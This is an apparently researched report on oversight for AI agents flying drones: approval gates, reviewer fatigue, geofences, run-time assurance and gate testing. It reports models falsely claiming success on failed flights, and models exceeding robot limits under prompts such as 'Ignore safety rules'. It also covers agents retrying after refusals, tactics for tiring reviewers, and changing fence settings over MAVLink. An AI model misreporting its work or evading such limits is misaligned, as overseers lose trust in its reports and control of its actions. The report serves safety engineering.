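Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested consent more directly. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents. Every descent contained a conflict, in which either an air traffic control instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried out the instruction badly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

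Drone operators face the same problem when they approve "takeoff" and the software also changes the flight mode. Training alone is unlikely to solve it, because trained airline pilots had it too.

### How often do people approve AI agents' requests?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of a programming agent approve 97% of its requests to run commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Neither figure measures safety by itself, because most commands are probably harmless and a user may reject a safe plan simply because they want a different result.

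Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Those who had answered more than 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click. But the gap is very large, so these reservations may not fully explain it.

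This decline in attention is usually called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points to pressure to deliver work as a cause, as well as habit. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain a command's effects.

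Better prompts can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's office tasks. Each person used one of four screens and saw six safe and six unsafe requests:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
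| The exact command details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organizing it around the consequence is less certain. Between the last two screens, it improved results by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests were unsafe, far more than a drone operator should see, and people tend to be less alert to rare dangers.

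These percentages can't serve as error rates for drone operators. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day and can often undo a mistake. The survey operator gets one main request per flight, stands near the aircraft and knows that a mistake could injure someone, so they will probably pay more attention. Someone who approves 120 flights an hour from a control room is much more like Anthropic's testers.

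### How many drones can one person supervise?

One person can supervise several drones because each flies by itself for a while between interventions. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from an existing formula for the upper limit:

number of vehicles = NT ÷ IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can manage without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to deal with it. If a drone flies for ten minutes between requests and each request takes 15 seconds, one operator can handle at most 600 ÷ 15 + 1 = 41 drones.

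But vehicles also have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

number of vehicles = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each request waits one minute, the limit falls from 41 drones to 9.

Cummings and Mitchell used data from their 12-person experiment to calculate that waiting time reduced the estimated limit by 36% to 67%. On average, operators took 81.5 seconds to deal with a vehicle, vehicles in a queue waited 35 seconds, and vehicles waited 263.7 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed they needed help. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these figures don't apply directly to real flights. But unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easy sessions and 72% in the hard ones, which is a good reason to give approval requests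 an audible alert.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 drones each fly six missions an hour and an operator needs 15 seconds to judge a request. If arming, takeoff and mission start each need separate approval, the operator receives 360 requests an hour, which take 90 minutes to judge. Requiring only one approval per mission plan reduces this to 120 requests and 30 minutes.

The thirty-minute workload assumes 15 seconds per request, which is close to the median time for the short description in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the screen with the most unsafe approvals. The table also shows the workload at 33.2 seconds, the median for their best screen. The last column uses a limit that Cummings and Mitchell take from earlier studies, in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

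| Time per request | Approvals per mission | Attention needed per hour for 20 drones | Drones per operator at 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 3 | 90 minutes | 9 |
| 15 seconds | 1 | 30 minutes | 28 |
| 33.2 seconds | 3 | 199 minutes | 4 |
| 33.2 seconds | 1 | 66 minutes | 12 |

A plan takes longer to read than a single command, so one approval per plan may save less time than the table shows. The table also leaves out time spent watching the flights, and its figures apply only if requests arrive evenly. If a gust of wind makes all 20 drones request a new route at once and the operator spends 15 seconds on each request, the last request waits 4 minutes and 45 seconds before the operator looks at it.

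### What happens when nobody answers?

If the drone is on the ground, the gate can treat silence as a refusal, and the drone stays where it is. An aircraft in flight keeps using its battery after a refusal, so it needs a default action. A quadcopter can usually hold its position for a while and then return along the approved path. A fixed-wing aircraft has to circle instead, which takes more space.

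The battery determines how long the aircraft can wait:

longest wait = (charge now − charge for the requested task − charge to get home and land − reserve) ÷ charge used per minute of waiting

Suppose the survey drone has 60% of its charge left when the agent requests the closer picture. The picture would use 3%, the trip home would use 15%, and the operator wants to keep 20% in reserve. If hovering uses 4% a minute, the drone can wait (60 − 3 − 15 − 20) ÷ 4 = 5.5 minutes. A fixed timeout would be too long for a drone with a low battery and needlessly short for one that has just taken off.

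In the example with the gust of wind, an operator who took 15 seconds per request could answer all 20 drones within 5.5 minutes. At 33.2 seconds per request, the operator could answer only the first nine in time. The gate should show the most urgent request first, and the other drones should start home without waiting for the operator.

Waymo's robotaxis had a similar problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure knocked out traffic lights across the city. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management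 failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about outages so that they could act more decisively.

This case shows that approval rules that work at a small scale can fail at a larger one. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. Bad weather or a closed landing site can affect a whole fleet, so a drone company should test its approval system with every aircraft sending requests at once.

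A veto rule works better for returning home than for taking off, because the drone does the safer thing if the operator doesn't respond. The gate can announce that the drone will return in 30 seconds unless the operator tells it to keep holding. If the operator approves the original request after the drone has turned for home, the gate should reject the late approval and require a new request.

The operator also needs to know that an answer has arrived. In Ludwig and colleagues' live flights, the operator sent the same command repeatedly when the supervising agent declined to take control. On an approval screen, a second press meant for one drone could approve the next drone's request. The screen should confirm the first answer and pause before it displays another request.

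Losing the radio link is a harder problem because no answer can reach the aircraft. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* examines military drones whose links an enemy may jam. The most capable models will probably run on computers away from the drone, though smaller ones can run on board.

If the model runs elsewhere, jamming can cut off the agent and the operator together, leaving the autopilot with its stored plan and failsafes. If the model runs on the drone, the agent can keep issuing commands when nobody can approve them, so the approval gate has to be on the drone too. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best are at least one to three years from fitting on most drones, so onboard agents may become more common.

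Before takeoff, the operator should decide whether the drone will finish its approved route or return home if it loses its link. Finishing may be reasonable over an empty field, but returning home is usually better over a public path, where someone could walk under the drone.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for asking people less often. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had 31 people supervise four simulated vehicles while software offered an improved plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The researchers asked them to review the plans when prompted, but only nine did. These nine changed about 30% of the plans and found up to 50% more targets than a person who accepted every plan. They found significantly fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when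 prompted every 120 seconds.

The comparison exaggerates how much an average operator would add, because the researchers analyzed only the nine who cooperated, who were also the best performers. It still shows that review can improve a plan. People helped most in deciding where to search but didn't improve target tracking, which required rapid calculations. An approval request should therefore ask the operator whether the drone is going to the right place, and software should handle the battery calculation.

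Cummings, Clare and Hart also found, in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), that rapid replanning could raise workload and reduce overall system performance. In a follow-up experiment, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, when operators could choose how often the software prompted them, most changed the frequency. Allowing this makes sense for suggested improvements, but operators should not be able to switch off requests to approve dangerous commands.

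*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) develops the same idea in a mathematical model of tired reviewers. In the model, sending reviewers more requests beyond a certain point makes the system less safe, because they start to approve without checking. This result doesn't come from an experiment with people, but it is consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured.

Attackers could also deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). An agent can tire reviewers even without an attacker. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. After two refusals of requests with the same purpose, a gate could make the drone hold or return and block further requests until the operator restarts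 the task.

**Showing the route and changes.** There is good evidence for giving reviewers more facts, but less for any particular display. Cummings, How and colleagues' software showed the current and proposed plans side by side, with shapes indicating how much area each would search, but they didn't compare this display with a simpler one. In Cummings and Mitchell's 12-person experiment, people with a timeline scored no better than people with a table, but with only three people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

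A map that marks changes still seems the best way to show a route, since coordinates alone don't show whether it crosses a public path. The map should also show earlier changes that make a routine-looking request dangerous, such as a change to the home position before a command to return there. Hossain and colleagues studied office versions of this problem and found that when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two most detailed screens.

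Rules set in advance reduce the number of approval requests but don't necessarily make people safer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow," "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

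The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group that used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that approved each action. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Software can enforce geofences and height limits without asking anyone, by rejecting commands that break them. Yan's result is therefore not an argument against these limits, but it does suggest that they protect less if a command that breaks one merely produces another approval request.

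**Planted test requests.** Anthropic used a planted dangerous request only to measure attention, not to improve it. A drone company could do the same by occasionally showing an operator a route over a crowded playground, using a system that cannot send the answer to any aircraft. It should run these tests only while the drones are on the ground and reveal each one immediately afterward. Twenty correct refusals in a row would still be limited evidence that an operator is attentive, since someone who misses 14% of dangerous requests would catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049).

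*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes further measures, including moving people between tasks and having them regularly work without AI. These are sensible for a control room, because an operator who never plans a route may lose the ability to recognize a bad one.

### Cognitive guardrails for search drones

A drone searching for a missing person may need to change its plan quickly when it finds a clue. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents CAIRN, a system that uses rules called cognitive guardrails to decide when a drone may change its plan by itself and when it must involve a person.

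CAIRN gives each search strategy a probability and updates it as clues arrive. How evenly the probabilities are spread, a quantity known as entropy, determines how much freedom the drones have:

| Strategy | One clear favorite | No clear favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Search the region | 65% | 23% |
| Search waterways | 12% | 22% |
| Search trails | 10% | 22% |
| Search shelters | 8% | 21% |
| Follow contours | 5% | 12% |

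The standard formula for entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each strategy's probability. It gives about 1.61 bits for the first set of probabilities and 2.29 for the second. The maximum for five strategies is 2.32. In the first case, a drone may continue the region search or switch to it, but needs approval to switch away from it. In the second, it may switch among the top four strategies if it notifies the operator, and needs approval only to follow contours.

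The drones therefore have more freedom when the system is less certain. This makes sense for choosing a search strategy, because little is lost by switching between two options that look equally good. But entropy doesn't measure danger, and a waterway search could take a drone low over swimmers. CAIRN handles danger separately. Language models in the roles of safety, ethics and regulation advisers review each plan and send disagreements to the operator. Fixed safety limits on altitude, range, area and battery use apply whatever the models recommend.

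Another guardrail compares the resources a task needs with its expected value. A drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object that could be a missing child's hat. If a task needs too many resources for its expected benefit, the drone saves the picture and location in a queue for later. This is a good way to handle unanswered requests, because the drone doesn't have to hover while it waits for an answer. However, either a person or CAIRN's planning software can approve a queued task, so the queue doesn't ensure that a person approves dangerous flights.

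Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in a simulation with seven profiles of missing persons, 20 clues and three locations. In their example, seven drones searched for a girl near a lake. One found a red hat by the shore, a human operator approved the switch to a waterway search, and that search located her. The system also dismissed irrelevant clues such as old adult boots.

The simulation left out takeoff and collision avoidance. Cleland-Huang and colleagues report that the system behaved as expected, but they didn't compare it with an ordinary grid search or measure how well operators judged its requests. They were still preparing to use the system on real drones.

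The agent was also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds for each stage that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Five such stages come before the request for human input, so the operator might not see the request until two and a half to nearly four minutes after the drone found the clue. A newer model may be faster, but the battery calculation has to include the agent's processing time as well as the time the operator takes to decide.

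## What must automatic limits do because approval cannot?

An approval gate acts only when the agent makes a request. A gust of wind, another aircraft on the same path or an agent that stalls halfway through an approved flight produces no request. In other emergencies the agent requests approval, but the operator answers too late.

### How far does a drone fly while someone decides?

At 10 meters per second, twice the speed of the survey drone, short delays become long distances:

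| What has to happen | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| DroneServer checks a command | 0.12 milliseconds | About 1 millimeter |
| A model takes one turn | 0.6 to 3.1 seconds | 6 to 31 meters |
| An operator answers quickly | 15 seconds | 150 meters |
| An operator reads a detailed screen | 33.2 seconds | 332 meters |

Ramos Silva and Burke measured the figures for the server and the models, which are medians. A single model turn has no upper time limit, so they give the model no task with a deadline.

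Models also time waits poorly. A model can let time pass only by making another tool call, so the length of a wait depends on how many calls it makes and how long each turn takes. In 110 simulated flights with an instruction to hold position for about ten seconds, the holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of them were within two seconds of ten. Suppose an operator approves a plan in which one drone waits ten seconds for another to pass and then crosses its path. The plan is sound, but the model may send the drone across almost nine seconds early, so code below the model has to do the timing.

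### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers already had a method, called run-time assurance, for flying with software that nobody can prove correct. A simple monitor that engineers can check thoroughly watches the complicated software, and a simple backup takes over when the monitor detects trouble. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 control design called the simplex architecture. The backup may fly less well than the software it replaces, as long as it is safe wherever that software operates.

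The standards organization ASTM International has published a practice for building such systems, numbered F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides them into five parts, which on an agent-controlled drone might look like this:

| Part | Job | On the survey drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work, without accepted proof that it is safe | The AI agent |
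| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the other parts use it | Code that rejects an impossible GPS jump |
| Safety monitor | Detects behavior that is about to become unsafe | Code that compares position and speed with the fence |
| Switch | Selects which function controls the vehicle | Code that shuts out the agent's commands |
| Recovery function | Keeps the vehicle safe | Braking, then returning or landing |

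Only the last four need to meet the required level of assurance. The owner could therefore replace the language model with a newer one without having to prove anything about the new model, as long as the other parts still cover everything it can do.

The monitor works with two boundaries. The outer one is the limit the vehicle must never cross, and if it does, the whole system has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the recovery function takes over. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the vehicle to stop:

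gap = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The delay runs from the sensor reading to the start of braking. At 10 meters per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 meters per second squared, the vehicle travels 5 meters during the delay and 10 while braking, so the gap is 15 meters. If the system had to wait 15 seconds for a person instead, the gap would be 150 + 10 = 160 meters. The survey points form a square only 90 meters across, so the fence would have to extend far over the neighboring land. ASTM requires designers to account for all such delays, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

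A monitor is useful only where a recovery is possible. ASTM expresses this as the overlap of two sets of operating conditions:

coverage = (conditions some monitor can detect) ∩ (conditions some recovery function can handle)

A monitor can detect a low battery anywhere, but over the middle of a lake, neither returning nor landing may save the drone. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers have to address such cases with a new monitor or recovery function, or prohibit flight under those conditions.

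The practice accounts for human failure. Its first worked example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force has fitted a version to its F-16s. The complex function here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When impact is imminent, the autopilot takes control, steers clear of the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

An operator who approves a bad route is in much the same position as that pilot, so the limits should apply to approved commands too. DroneServer already applies its limits to confirmed commands.

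The pilot also needs protection from a faulty monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for automatic ground collision avoidance, including that the pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. The system also must not begin a recovery when one of its supporting parts has failed. On a drone, a person should be able to interrupt the monitor or switch it off, but the agent should not.

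### What a server that only refuses leaves out

Ramos Silva and Burke based DroneServer on run-time assurance, but they identify two differences from the F3269 standard. Under F3269, a formal safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor, and DroneServer has had none. F3269 also calls for the monitor to hand control to a recovery function, whereas in most cases DroneServer only refuses the command.

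Refusing a dangerous command is enough when the aircraft is already safe. During one real flight, a script sent a target 30 meters outside the fence. The server refused it, and the aircraft held its position and later landed normally.

The server has no command to refuse if wind pushes a drone toward the fence while the model is working on its next turn, or if the drone is already moving too fast to stop in time. DroneServer intervenes by itself only when supervising a complete flight plan, and it then checks the vehicle about every two seconds. At 10 meters per second, the drone travels about 20 meters between checks, which would be a long gap near a road. The autopilot tracks the aircraft's position much more often, so it is a better place for the monitor and the recovery.

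### An order to fly 50 kilometers away

Ramos Silva and Burke tested the fence by ordering models to fly to a point 50 kilometers away, far outside the permitted zone. Eleven models received the order five times on each of two simulated autopilots, for a total of 110 trials. In 48 trials, the model declined and sent no command to go there. In the other 62, the model tried, but the server rejected every command that would have crossed the fence, and no aircraft left the zone.

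They also ran the mission through MAVLinkMCP, the older open-source server that DroneServer was developed from. MAVLinkMCP has no fence, and aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even 17% is far too high for a drone near an airport. The models' own judgment prevented some flights outside the zone, but it clearly can't replace a fence.

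The test was easy to pass, because any working boundary check would reject a target 50 kilometers away. It reveals little about how the fence would handle a target one meter outside the boundary or an aircraft that drifts across it. During their campaign, Ramos Silva and Burke also found a defect in the altitude check that could have hidden a fence breach. They fixed it eight days after the first scored flight.

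The fence is also two-dimensional, with a separate altitude limit, so it can't, for example, allow flight up to 50 meters over the field but only 20 meters beside the road. Commands from other MAVLink programs bypass it, along with every other check in the server.

A geofence enforced by the autopilot applies to commands from every sender. However, *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) notes that MAVLink also carries fence settings, so a program that can't send the vehicle past the fence may be able to change where the fence is.

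Using both fences is better than choosing one. Deepak61296's tool switches on the autopilot's fence when the user enables flight functions. By default, it then refuses any change the agent requests to fence, failsafe or arming parameters, because raising a fence's radius can weaken it as much as switching it off. This keeps the agent from moving the fence through the tool, but other senders could still move it unless the owner uses message signing or otherwise keeps them off the link.

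### How often do models exceed a robot's limits?

ROSClaw is software that connects language models to robots and checks each proposed action before it runs. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) used the software to compare four models from early 2026 under the same limits. On a small wheeled robot, it blocked speeds above 1 meter per second, turns faster than 1.5 radians per second and any function outside an approved list.

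The researchers gave each model ten prompts designed to push it past these limits, such as "Go as fast as you can" and "Ignore safety rules." They ran each prompt ten times on the wheeled robot and five times on a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The table shows how often a prompt led to at least one blocked action:

| Model | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot | Humanoid | Blocked actions per 100 prompts, wheeled robot |
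|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% | 78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% | 121 |

ROSClaw blocked all of these actions. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 may be due to chance, but the spread across all four models is not. Cardenas and colleagues attribute the higher rates on the more complex robots to those robots' extra functions, such as different gaits, which give a model more ways to break a rule.

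These rates come from prompts that invited forbidden actions, so they don't predict how often a model would exceed a limit during an ordinary survey. But they show why an owner shouldn't rely on one model's good record, since changing one setting can bring in a model that proposes several times as many forbidden actions. The last column also gives a rough idea of the operator's workload if each blocked action became an approval request. The same 100 prompts would produce 18 requests with one model and 121 with another.

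Showing the model the speed limits helped only somewhat. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 12% to 9% in ROSClaw and from 22% to 14% in ROSA, a similar system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The limits should be in the model's instructions because they prevent some bad requests, but a separate check still has to enforce them.

Some models also kept sending the same blocked command. This accounted for 19% of all failures on structured tasks and 31% of Llama's. ROSClaw had no automatic way to break such a loop.

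A similar loop could occur on a drone with a recovery function if the agent flies to the fence, the recovery function brings the aircraft back, and the agent regains control and flies to the fence again. ASTM advises designers to prevent this kind of frequent switching. F3269 allows the monitor to return control to the complex function once its behavior is acceptable, but being back inside the fence is poor evidence that a manipulated agent's behavior has changed. It is safer for the drone to hold or land after a recovery until a person gives control back to the agent. Approval works well here because the aircraft is safe while it waits.

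ROSClaw's standard limits don't prevent collisions, because a robot can obey the speed limit and still hit someone. Cardenas and colleagues offer an optional guard that uses a laser sensor to block forward motion within 35 centimeters of an obstacle. That distance may suit a slow wheeled robot but is far too short for a drone flying at 10 meters per second.

### Controls that need neither the model nor an approver

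The safety pilot's radio kill switch bypasses both the server and the model. Ramos Silva and Burke used it once on each of their two GPS-guided aircraft. Both uses succeeded, which confirms that the switch was connected properly but is little evidence of its reliability. It also works only if someone is watching and within radio range. F3269 allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but a drone out of the pilot's sight needs an automatic one.

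Ramos Silva and Burke set the aircraft to land automatically if it lost its link or its battery ran low. They had the operator test these failsafes before flight, but their recorded results don't include those tests. Landing automatically is suitable inside a cage, but not over a road or a lake.

Deepak61296's tool sets the aircraft to return home if it stops receiving heartbeats, the regular messages that show a ground station is still connected. This covers a crashed server or a broken radio link, but it may not cover a stalled model, because the server could keep sending heartbeats while the model produces nothing. A separate timer for the agent's progress would catch the stall. The developer hasn't yet flown the tool on a real aircraft and warns in the documentation that its protections don't replace a person with a kill switch.

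**Collision avoidance.** NASA's ICAROUS software calculates maneuvers to avoid obstacles and other aircraft. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) gives an example rule that keeps aircraft at least 250 feet (76 meters) apart horizontally and 50 feet (15 meters) vertically. Two drones flying straight at each other, each at 10 meters per second, would close a 76-meter gap in 3.8 seconds. A slow AI model could complete one turn in that time, but an operator would still be reading the request.

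The same NASA project adds monitors that alert the operator when the aircraft breaks a rule, so the operator can return it to a safe state. An alert is useful for slow problems, such as a drone drifting off its route. In the head-on case, the software has to turn the drone first and inform the operator afterward. Burke and other colleagues have also built automatic avoidance between drones, with a fixed response and no person in the loop.

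### Can good limits replace approval?

These results could support an argument for dropping approval altogether. DroneServer's fence held in every trial, while people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests even with the best screen. Software also responds in less than a millisecond and doesn't get tired.

The argument is convincing inside a netted cage. Ramos Silva and Burke's real aircraft weighed less than 250 grams and was limited to a height of 3 meters and a speed of 2 meters per second. At those limits, its height and speed give it less than 8 joules of energy, compared with 417 for the 2-kilogram drone considered earlier. Once someone has checked that the cage is empty, any route the agent chooses is acceptable, and a person has little left to decide.

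Outdoors, a geofence also allows flights that nobody wants. The agent could survey the wrong field, hover outside a neighbor's window or land on a path where children are walking, all within the permitted area and height. A planted instruction could lead it to do any of these without breaking a limit.

DroneServer's results show that a contained flight can still fail. No aircraft left its permitted zone, but 124 of 1,037 scored flights failed. Approval wouldn't have prevented all of those failures either. In 11 of them, the model's plan was correct and an operator could rightly have approved it, but a server fault prevented the aircraft from flying it.

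Limits can replace approval of individual flights only where every flight they permit would be acceptable. Flying inside a cage meets that condition, and flying over an empty field with no road or house nearby may come close. Even then, someone has to choose the limits and check that the area is still empty, which amounts to approving all the permitted flights at once.

Elsewhere, the operator's approval can set the limits. Once the operator has approved the survey route, the gate could create a corridor that extends 10 meters to each side of it. For the 640-meter route, the corridor would cover about 1.3 hectares, roughly a tenth of the 12.6-hectare circle that hieutachi's tool permits by default. If the agent sent the drone toward the wrong field, the drone would leave the corridor within seconds and could stop and hold its position without waiting for anyone.

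If the corridor is narrow, a strong gust could push a properly working drone out of it and cause a false alarm. ASTM advises designers to choose a trigger threshold with an acceptable rate of false alarms. On the survey, a false alarm would mean a short hover and one more request to the operator, so the corridor can be fairly narrow. A corridor limit can't detect a person who walks in after the approval, so the drone also needs a sensor that can, or an operator at the site with a stop control.

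## How can a gate be tested and verified?

A gate can work through months of ordinary flights and fail on the first unusual one, so an uneventful record is weak evidence. Testing runs the gate on chosen cases. Formal verification proves something about every case, but only within a precise description of the software. Both need a statement of what the gate must do:

1. Every path from the agent to the vehicle passes through the gate.
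2. No gated command reaches the vehicle without a valid approval.
3. An approval covers only what the person approved.
4. An error in the gate blocks the command.
5. Recovery commands still work.

### Two exact properties

Conditions 2 and 3 combine into an approval property. Let F(c, t) be the fingerprint of command c at time t, calculated from the vehicle, parameters, plan, fence and home position.

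The *approval property* is that if the autopilot receives a gated command c at time t, there is an approval a such that answer(a) = yes, terms(a) = F(c, t), given(a) < t < expiry(a), and no earlier command used a.

In words, a person approved this exact command and its exact settings, and the approval has not expired or been used before. If one approval covers arming, takeoff and mission start, the three count as one command.

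The property is about what the autopilot receives because a gate can't log a command that bypasses it. If an agent arms the drone through a USB cable, the gate's log shows no problem even though the property doesn't hold. A tester therefore has to record the messages at the vehicle and match each gated command to an approval, which also tests condition 1.

A gate that refuses everything would satisfy the approval property, so condition 5 needs a property of its own.

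*Recovery property:* if the agent requests a recovery command r at time t, the autopilot receives r no later than t + d.

Here d is the longest acceptable delay. With d set to 0.1 seconds, an aircraft flying at 5 meters per second travels up to half a meter before the command arrives. The property should hold even when the disk is full, the map service is down or the operator is halfway through another request. It can't hold if the gate program has crashed, so the operator's direct link and the autopilot's failsafes need separate tests.

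Condition 4 is easy to get wrong. For example, a rule might allow takeoff when the sensor has *not* detected a person. If the sensor fails and the software treats the missing reading as "no detection", the rule will allow takeoff. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for AI agents' tool calls that avoids this problem. It distinguishes a rule that is false from one it could not evaluate, and allows a call only if every relevant rule ran without an error. A tester can check the survey drone by unplugging the sensor, requesting takeoff and confirming that the gate refuses.

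### DroneServer's tests

The fullest published example is DroneServer, although it has no human approval step to test:

| Level | Number | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 937 | Each tool and each safety check by itself |
| Integration tests | 116 | The server with simulated ArduPilot and PX4 autopilots |
| Adversarial cases | 29 | Attempts to defeat the safety checks |
| Scored flights in simulation | 1,010 | Language models flying ten standard missions |
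| Scored flights on real aircraft | 27 | Language models flying two small quadcopters in a netted cage |

One test confirms that every tool goes through the safety checks, so a developer who adds a tool and forgets the checks gets an error. This test covers condition 1 inside the server, but not for other programs that send MAVLink. Ramos Silva and Burke have only unit tests for condition 4. They ran 61 of the server's 98 tools against a simulated autopilot.

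Each flight was judged as a pass or fail using a separate telemetry recorder, the server's audit log and a capture of the MAVLink traffic. The language model took no part in that judgment and could not write to any of the three. A gate test should copy this arrangement, because checking the approval property requires the same traffic capture.

The tests found defects in the safety layer, including the faulty altitude check and the emergency-stop mode that at first cut the motors without requiring a code. Ramos Silva and Burke originally scored the trial that exposed the missing code requirement as a pass, because the mistake was theirs, not the model's. They later changed it to a failure, which is surely right, since the destructive command did run. They fixed both defects partway through the campaign, so the earlier flights tested an older version of the safety layer.

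They also made other changes after trials had been flown, and list six that made passing easier. In the mission that used a map service, failures fell from 27 to 14 after they repaired three server defects. Passes on the long mission rose from one in nine to three in nine after they raised the limits on turns and cost. After another repair, 22 of the 49 PX4 trials that had previously failed passed when flown again.

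It is normal to repair a server and test it again, but the researchers replaced only the failed or interrupted trials. A model that succeeds half the time would score higher after retrying its failures, even if the repair did nothing. When the researchers repeated 17 PX4 trials that had passed, only 14 passed again, which shows how much luck affected the results. Anyone testing a gate should set the pass criteria in advance and rerun the whole set of trials after each repair.

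The choice of criteria can matter more than any repair. Eight of the eleven main models passed at least 90% of the routine missions on ArduPilot, but only one did when passing also required the ten-second hold in the first mission. Testing a gate by whether the aircraft landed safely would be similarly lenient, because an unapproved flight can also land safely.

Nobody outside the team tested the system. AI coding agents wrote the server and ran the test campaigns under the direction of Ramos Silva and Burke, who checked the results against flight records. A separate automated review of the safety code found more defects, which they then fixed. The system behaved as specified in all 29 adversarial cases, but the people who designed the defenses also wrote the attacks.

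Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote a scripted baseline, an ordinary program that called the same tools without a language model. It passed all eight missions it flew on ArduPilot and, after they repaired the server, all 40 of its runs on PX4. It was faster than the models and kept exact time. If a script and a model both fail a mission, the server or the test is the likely cause. The comparison between the script and the models isn't exact, because the script flew simpler or different versions of three missions.

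A script is also better than a model for attacking a gate, because it sends the dangerous command every time. In DroneServer's geofence trials, models often declined the order, so the trials tested the fence only 62 times. According to PyPI, mavctl has a dry-run option that applies the same guards to a command without sending it to the vehicle, so a script could try thousands of commands at no risk. But a dry run tests only the decision, so someone still has to check that a refused command is not sent over the radio link.

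The gate should run the same way in simulation and in flight, regardless of which the model believes it is in, because a model can be wrong about this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Claude models discounted evidence that they were attacking real systems.

### What false success reports mean for logs and approvers

Models reported success in 62 of DroneServer's 124 failed flights. In five of these, the server had sent the model a false message that the mission was complete, so neither a model's report nor the server's status message is proof that a flight succeeded.

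The other 913 flights passed. If the models reported all of them as successes, about 6% of all success reports were false (62 of 975), rather than half. At that rate, an operator who flies 20 surveys a day would get roughly one false success report a day.

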